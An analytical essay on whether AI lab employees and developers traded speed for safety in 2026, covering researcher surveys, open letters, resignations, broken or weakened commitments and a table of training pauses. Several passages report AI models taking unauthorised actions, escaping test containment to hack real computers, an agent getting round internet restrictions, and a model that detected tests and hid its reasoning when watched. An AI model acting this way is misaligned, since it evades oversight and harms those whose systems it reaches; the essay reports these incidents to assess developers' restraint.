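Among lab employees, curiosity is hard to separate from belief in AI's benefits. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The models that worry staff most are also the most exciting to work with. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI employee who supports preparing for a slowdown but opposes stopping, and who hopes that AI will help in "eliminating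 death and disease". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wishes they were harder to find.

### Geoffrey Hinton's explanations

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies today's AI models and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to *The New Yorker*. He was echoing Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems.

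In May 2023, Hinton left Google and gave *The New York Times* a different explanation, saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He had resigned so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. He also no longer thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. After winning the Nobel Prize, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but worried about where it might lead.

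Hinton's testimony is good evidence that curiosity can outweigh a known risk of political abuse. It is weaker evidence that curiosity can outweigh the risk of losing control of AI, because someone who thinks that danger is half a century away has little reason to stop today. Hinton also spoke out when his career was nearly over and his reputation was secure, so he had much less to lose than a 30-year-old researcher would. In September 2026 he agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

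### What researchers tell surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its largest survey, in autumn 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Most respondents didn't want AI to slow down, even though a slowdown wouldn't have put them behind their rivals. In 2023, at least, many researchers seem to have carried on because they thought it was a good idea, rather than because competition trapped them.

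They held this view despite serious doubts. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Carrying on is consistent with such beliefs if the benefits are large enough, though researchers who accept the risk also accept it for everyone else. In Jones's model, for instance, a one-time extinction risk of 10% would be unacceptable for faster growth alone but acceptable if AI also doubled life expectancy.

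AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that by December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people to the later survey, and about 10% responded. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake, and did not publish the results until September 2026.

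The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2098. The extinction result seems less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth, according to its *FAQ*.

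Low response rates are a bigger worry. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but within each group, worried people may still have been more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that people who choose a career in AI are unusually hopeful about it, which could bias the results the other way. Staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

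Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered a version of the extinction question before a talk on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

A more recent but much smaller survey, by the website Cybernews, suggests growing support for restraint. In October 2026 nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted the development of the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports, apparently from the same survey, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey also found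 that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so support for a slower pace does not require pessimism about the technology.

### How experts rank competition and governance failure

Surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence about whether race dynamics or weak governance worries them more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to compare the two. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

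The experts judged 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The money threshold is fairly low, since Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost about that much each year.

Experts rated competitive dynamics, in which developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing, 3.49 out of 5 for severity. This tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. Governance failure, which covers rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, ranked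 outside the top five for severity, and the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 14%.

The experts also considered what would happen if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. This is limited evidence that a race can be restrained, because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert could imagine a different set. They also caution that high ratings have more room to fall. The estimate assumes that the efforts are made, so it doesn't measure how likely governments are to make them.

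The probabilities deserve less trust than the rankings. Experts on a particular danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and some panel members had nominated themselves. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey, and as few as 34 experts rated some of the risks.

The panel held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies chiefly responsible for reducing most of the risks. In an earlier survey, from 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about good practice, and 51 replied. 98% of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders audit it. Endorsing these practices is easier than supporting a law with penalties, but the result is strong evidence against the claim that people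 in the field reject oversight on principle.

### Letters, resignations and leaks

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement on competitive pressure mentioned earlier. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as intended for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

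The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Few people signed from Elon Musk's AI company, if any. An early count by the researcher Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

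| Company | Employees | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the staff had not signed, but many of them work in sales or administration, and those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree. The signatures are better evidence of what senior researchers believe than of what they would give up, because signing carried little risk for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the request, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

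Mowshowitz thinks the statement's modest wording was wise because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the wording hides the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could offer.

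Speaking out used to be riskier. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, and six of them withheld their names, as The Hill reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, and he kept the shares.

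People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a public statement, so resignations are better evidence of conviction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, better information would do little to slow Anthropic. However, he is one witness, and people who resign in protest are likely to have a darker view than colleagues who stay.

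Some AI researchers who leave a company over safety concerns join or start a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly over safety, and built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

More than two dozen unnamed people told Mills that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

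Two dozen sources are too few to establish how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree, and people who talk to reporters are often unhappy. But the sources' concern fits what the companies have admitted about models that escaped from tests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", so withholding it from customers would solve only part of the problem.

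Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's November essay but said that the company should be judged by its actions. According to Common Dreams, he complained that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock thinks Anthropic wants to automate AI research with as little oversight as possible. He proposed testing this by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

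### "Others will do it anyway"

Hinton's "normal excuse" is probably the most common defence of dangerous research. Set out in full, it has four steps:

1. If I refuse, somebody equally able will do the same work at about the same time.
2. The danger will therefore be the same whether I refuse or not.
3. Refusing would cost me my income, work I enjoy, and any influence over the result.
4. So I should carry on.

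Most individual researchers could probably stop working on AI without slowing it much. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what would have happened if various resources had been halved over the previous decade, respondents thought that halving researchers' effort would have slowed AI less than halving the fall in computing costs. The comparison is rough because some answers suggested that people had misunderstood the question. But if losing half of all research effort would not have been decisive, losing one person's would probably have had little effect. Researchers may also become easier to replace as AI models do more of their work.

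In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her refusal worked because the law required her approval and the manufacturer could not apply to another agency. An AI regulator with the power to block a model would give individual staff members the same kind of influence.

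Employees have more power when they act together than alone. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within days. The employees were trying to restore Altman, and they also had a lucrative share sale at stake. But a workforce that could overrule its board could presumably also refuse to train a model.

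Even a successful protest may only move the work elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and other contractors continued the programme. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic rejected the US Department of War's terms for military use of its models early in 2026, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept them. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a joint letter saying that officials were dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy works only if none of them knows where the others stand.

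Amodei's estimates of the gaps between competitors suggest roughly how long a whole company could delay frontier AI by stopping development. If a company behind the leader stopped, the frontier would keep moving at the leader's pace. If the leader stopped, the frontier would stall until the runner-up caught up, which would take a few months at most. If all the leading American companies stopped, it would stall for six to twelve months, until Chinese developers caught up. These delays could be longer, because followers learn from the leader's models, or shorter, because rivals could hire the stopped company's staff and rent its chips.

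The value of slowing down by a few months depends on how people use the time. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think a slowdown was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. He now thinks six extra months might be decisive.

Amodei applies the argument to countries when he says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These rivals are real, unlike the German bomb that Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos to counter. But the argument only supports refusing to stop alone. It is not a reason to reject an enforceable agreement to stop together, and the July signatories were asking for the means to make one.

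The last step of the argument also faces a moral objection. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. George needs the money, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. His point makes "others will do it" an incomplete defence even when it is true, although it does not make refusal more effective.

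Many people in AI companies would say that they can make the work safer from inside. This is plausible for someone who designs safety tests or can veto a release, but less so for someone who only makes training faster. The claim is also convenient, because people who stay for influence keep their salaries and shares. It is easier to believe if they say in advance what would make them leave. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

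## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

Amodei promised to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but that condition has never been met, so nobody can check whether he would keep his promise. Outsiders can at least partly check other promises AI companies have made. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had to choose several times between keeping to schedule and dealing with a safety problem.

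### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having staff and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, publishing reports on what the models could do, and protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

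In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

A low score does not always mean a broken promise, because companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights. The average also includes firms such as Adobe that are not frontier developers. Companies with high scores might have done the same without the pledge. But later evidence suggests that security was weak. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he considered typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding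 across the industry (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, made a firmer promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Some companies missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by then and released the final version in August 2025. Google published its framework on time but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which followed some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them.

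Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, which was central to what they had promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to pause if it never specified when it would do so.

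### Anthropic drops its promise to halt

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. This was one of the strictest promises in the industry. On 24 February 2026, the company adopted a new version of the policy without that promise. It now publishes safety plans and regular risk reports instead, and would delay development only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and it had a significant lead over its competitors.

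Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead. According to Quartz, the company also blamed a political climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The condition about Anthropic's lead greatly weakens the promise. If leads are as short as Amodei estimates, Anthropic would seldom be far enough ahead to have to wait. In June 2026 his co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, defended similar reasoning. According to Quartz, they argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who led the field, and that under a joint agreement "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

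OpenAI had already made its own promises conditional in 2025, when its framework began allowing it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI attached conditions to this, including that it would announce any such change publicly. By early 2026, the written policies of both leading developers let their competitors' behaviour influence how careful they had to be, as the theory of race dynamics predicts.

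### Earlier models that companies held back

Developers had delayed models before. mtslive recalls in *OpenAI paces the frontier* that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious uses, and later spent seven months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. The decision did little to slow the industry because OpenAI was almost ready with a similar product, ChatGPT, which it released about three months later, starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

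A smaller conflict arose in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals' launches were putting pressure on the company, which was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, Amodei told his staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the tests had gone badly.

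All these decisions were about releasing models the companies had already trained. According to mtslive, OpenAI had never announced limits on training, or on its staff's use of a model, until August 2026.

### What developers held back in 2026

The table lists the main steps OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

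| When | What the company held back | For how long | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | The model's hacking ability | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some of it | Unauthorised actions by models in tests | Not published |
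| Summer | Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given | The same incidents | Not published |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost", with no figure |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Included above |
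| September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had more safeguards | An agent that got round internet restrictions | Not published |
| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks | Lost sales, not published |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of some new models and full internal use of one | Until safeguards improved | Filters against misuse below its standard, and unfinished tests | "Costly delays", with no figure |
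| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety work |
| From November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Fear of recursive self-improvement | Probably small |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which models reached real computers during tests that the companies meant to keep contained. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests and that an outside testing environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

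These pauses covered only parts of the companies' work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two-week figure understates the disruption, however. OpenAI wrote in August that "a significant number" of the jobs involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Anthropic gave no date for resuming outside cyber tests, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

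In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This may be the strongest case of restraint in the table. The company had planned the launch, and its own tests gave it a reason to cancel. But it continued the product line, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of the year.

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. At the estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 30% in that time. Anthropic would probably lose less progress than that, because it can keep improving its existing models during the delay. Amodei nevertheless called the delay very substantial.

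The 14-day wait slows research less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, they would lose the equivalent of 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work over 14 days, compared with 18 days over a 90-day wait. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic decides which work qualifies, and a method for making a model more reliable could easily count as both safety research and a capability improvement.

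### What reached the market meanwhile

Customers would hardly have noticed that any developer had slowed down, because new models kept coming out. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents.

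These releases don't prove that Anthropic's latest delay did the company no harm. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the delay affects an unreleased generation of models and leaves the current ones on sale. Any customers Anthropic loses because of the delay will leave in 2027, when the next Claude arrives late and a rival's model may already be available. Google's releases do show that a major competitor was still bringing out new models while Anthropic delayed its next one.

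### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei writes that it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

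He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Congress did not vote on it, and a company that ignored its auditor would owe no fine because no statute sets a penalty for breaking it. It also gave no official the power to stop a training run.

Other laws may give the accord some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so against firms that broke their privacy promises. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its controls. Either would have to prove that the company misled people, which is difficult when the promise is as vague as having internal controls.

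The closest precedent for the accord is the White House commitments of 2023. If companies treat the accord the same way, compliance will vary widely, and outsiders will find it hardest to judge in areas that companies keep secret, such as security. The accord could still help if the auditors' findings reach the other signatories, because in models of repeated competition, firms hold back more readily when they can see their rivals doing the same.

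### The case that incentives won

Critics of the companies can point out that nearly all the restraint in 2026 was brief or partial, and that most of it followed something alarming. Axios sums up both companies' record with "But neither is stopping." A well-known commentator who posts as Roon, and whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked for the next one to come before any loss of control (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

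The release of Astra supports the critics. According to Rodriguez, the model detected that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous cyber abilities, but it treated the lack of a clear answer as permission to go ahead, when a drug regulator would normally wait.

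OpenAI's August pause also seems to have been too short, or to have dealt with too few of the problems. The company spent it strengthening its research systems, but on 20 September an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access.

A short pause can still be adequate, though. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, and she considered the August pause a good sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that measure, the pause's length matters less than whether OpenAI fixed the problem. The September escape suggests that it had not, although OpenAI responded with a broader pause than in August.

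Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder for the critics to explain. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. If that is true, the company gave up several weeks as a precaution that its revised policy did not clearly require.

### What restraint cost

About three weeks after employees of AI companies published their July statement on competitive pressure, OpenAI announced that it had slowed part of its work. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI was evidently able to resist the competitive pressure for a few weeks.

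Outsiders can estimate only a few of the costs. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year in late 2025, so even $15 million is less than seven hours' revenue. The estimate excludes the training pause, which probably cost much more. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI has to keep paying for this after public attention fades, so it is better evidence of commitment than a two-week pause.

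Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. In November the company began to move more than 100 other staff, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Together these groups are about 4% or 5% of the staff that LinkedIn lists for the company. The share may be larger among its best model-builders.

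The clearest case of a developer sacrificing speed for safety was probably Anthropic's delay of Mythos. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes the remark and complains that the much shorter delay in November got far more publicity. If Amodei's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up much of its lead because of a danger it had found, although no law required it to. That would come close to refuting the claim that developers always press on.

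The Mythos case does not quite meet that standard. The estimate is Amodei's own, and some partners could use the model while the public could not. Anthropic postponed income from its best model but could still use it for its own research, including developing the next model. Outsiders can't tell how much the company slowed that work.

### Caution as a commercial asset

Caution can also be good for business, since it may appeal to customers who worry about security, recruits who worry about AI, and politicians deciding which companies to trust. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's first essay on pacing as marketing before a stock market listing, while others thought its proposal did nowhere near enough. The technology investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic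 in the long run. Olson (2026) adds in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the pretraining announcement, which seems to support this view. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy.

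Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, warning that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership, which does look opportunistic. But because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, the disclosure also makes it more likely that the delay was real and that managers expected it to hurt the business.

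Investors have not always rewarded restraint. After four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in September, world markets fell the next Monday. Anthropic's caution also won it little goodwill among its strictest critics. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

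Some of the developers' restraint began before the public could reward it. Anthropic did not disclose its summer pauses until 31 August, several weeks after the incidents, and Amodei did not say what the Mythos delay had cost until October. Developers who held back only for their image would have wanted the public to know at once. But the restraint also began while both companies were trying to recover from embarrassing break-ins, and another one might have brought lawsuits or a government order. Protecting the company and protecting the public required much the same steps that summer, so the pauses cannot show which mattered more to the people who ordered them.

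### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei calls competition on safety a "race to the top", and he thinks customers, journalists and recruits can all drive it. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Several practices have spread in this way. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies within about eight months. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI said it would do the same, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. In his June essay Amodei had already welcomed seeing "our peers come around to the same positions". The sequence fits his theory, though some of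 these companies might have adopted the practices anyway as their models became more dangerous.

The safety measures that spread most easily required little of developers, and some were weaker in practice than announced. Mowshowitz praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but says that the companies are not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He argues that the safety gains do not justify the race to superintelligence if even the best practice in the industry is inadequate.

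Competition has also lowered safety standards. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did, and because rivals would carry on, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt. Both changes concerned decisions not to build or release something, the kind of safety measure that sets a developer back most. A rival can publish a similar report or use an evaluator without falling behind, but it can't match a delay without accepting the same loss.

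OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic's example leads the industry, because each company was dealing with its own incidents and OpenAI announced its pause first. The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait will provide a better test, since both require a sacrifice and Anthropic has asked for similar limits on everyone. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond. Amodei wants a law because he does not expect example to be enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

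### What outsiders cannot observe

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A company could set a date it did not expect to meet and later describe the delay as caution. Engineering problems and chip shortages also delay training runs, and a company might prefer to give safety as the reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

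Outsiders have difficulty seeing when a company quietly cuts safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. Former staff told *Fortune* in 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team that May. *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that spring to meet a launch date. The public learned of both cases only because staff talked to reporters.

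A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Axios reports that several senior safety staff had recently left the company. Outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart whether OpenAI does as much work on these risks as before. The company announced its training pause within days of these reports.

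Sometimes companies do not know how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models that later attacked other organisations' computers. A developer cannot choose safety over speed if it does not know the two conflict, and a company that spends less on testing will discover fewer of these conflicts.

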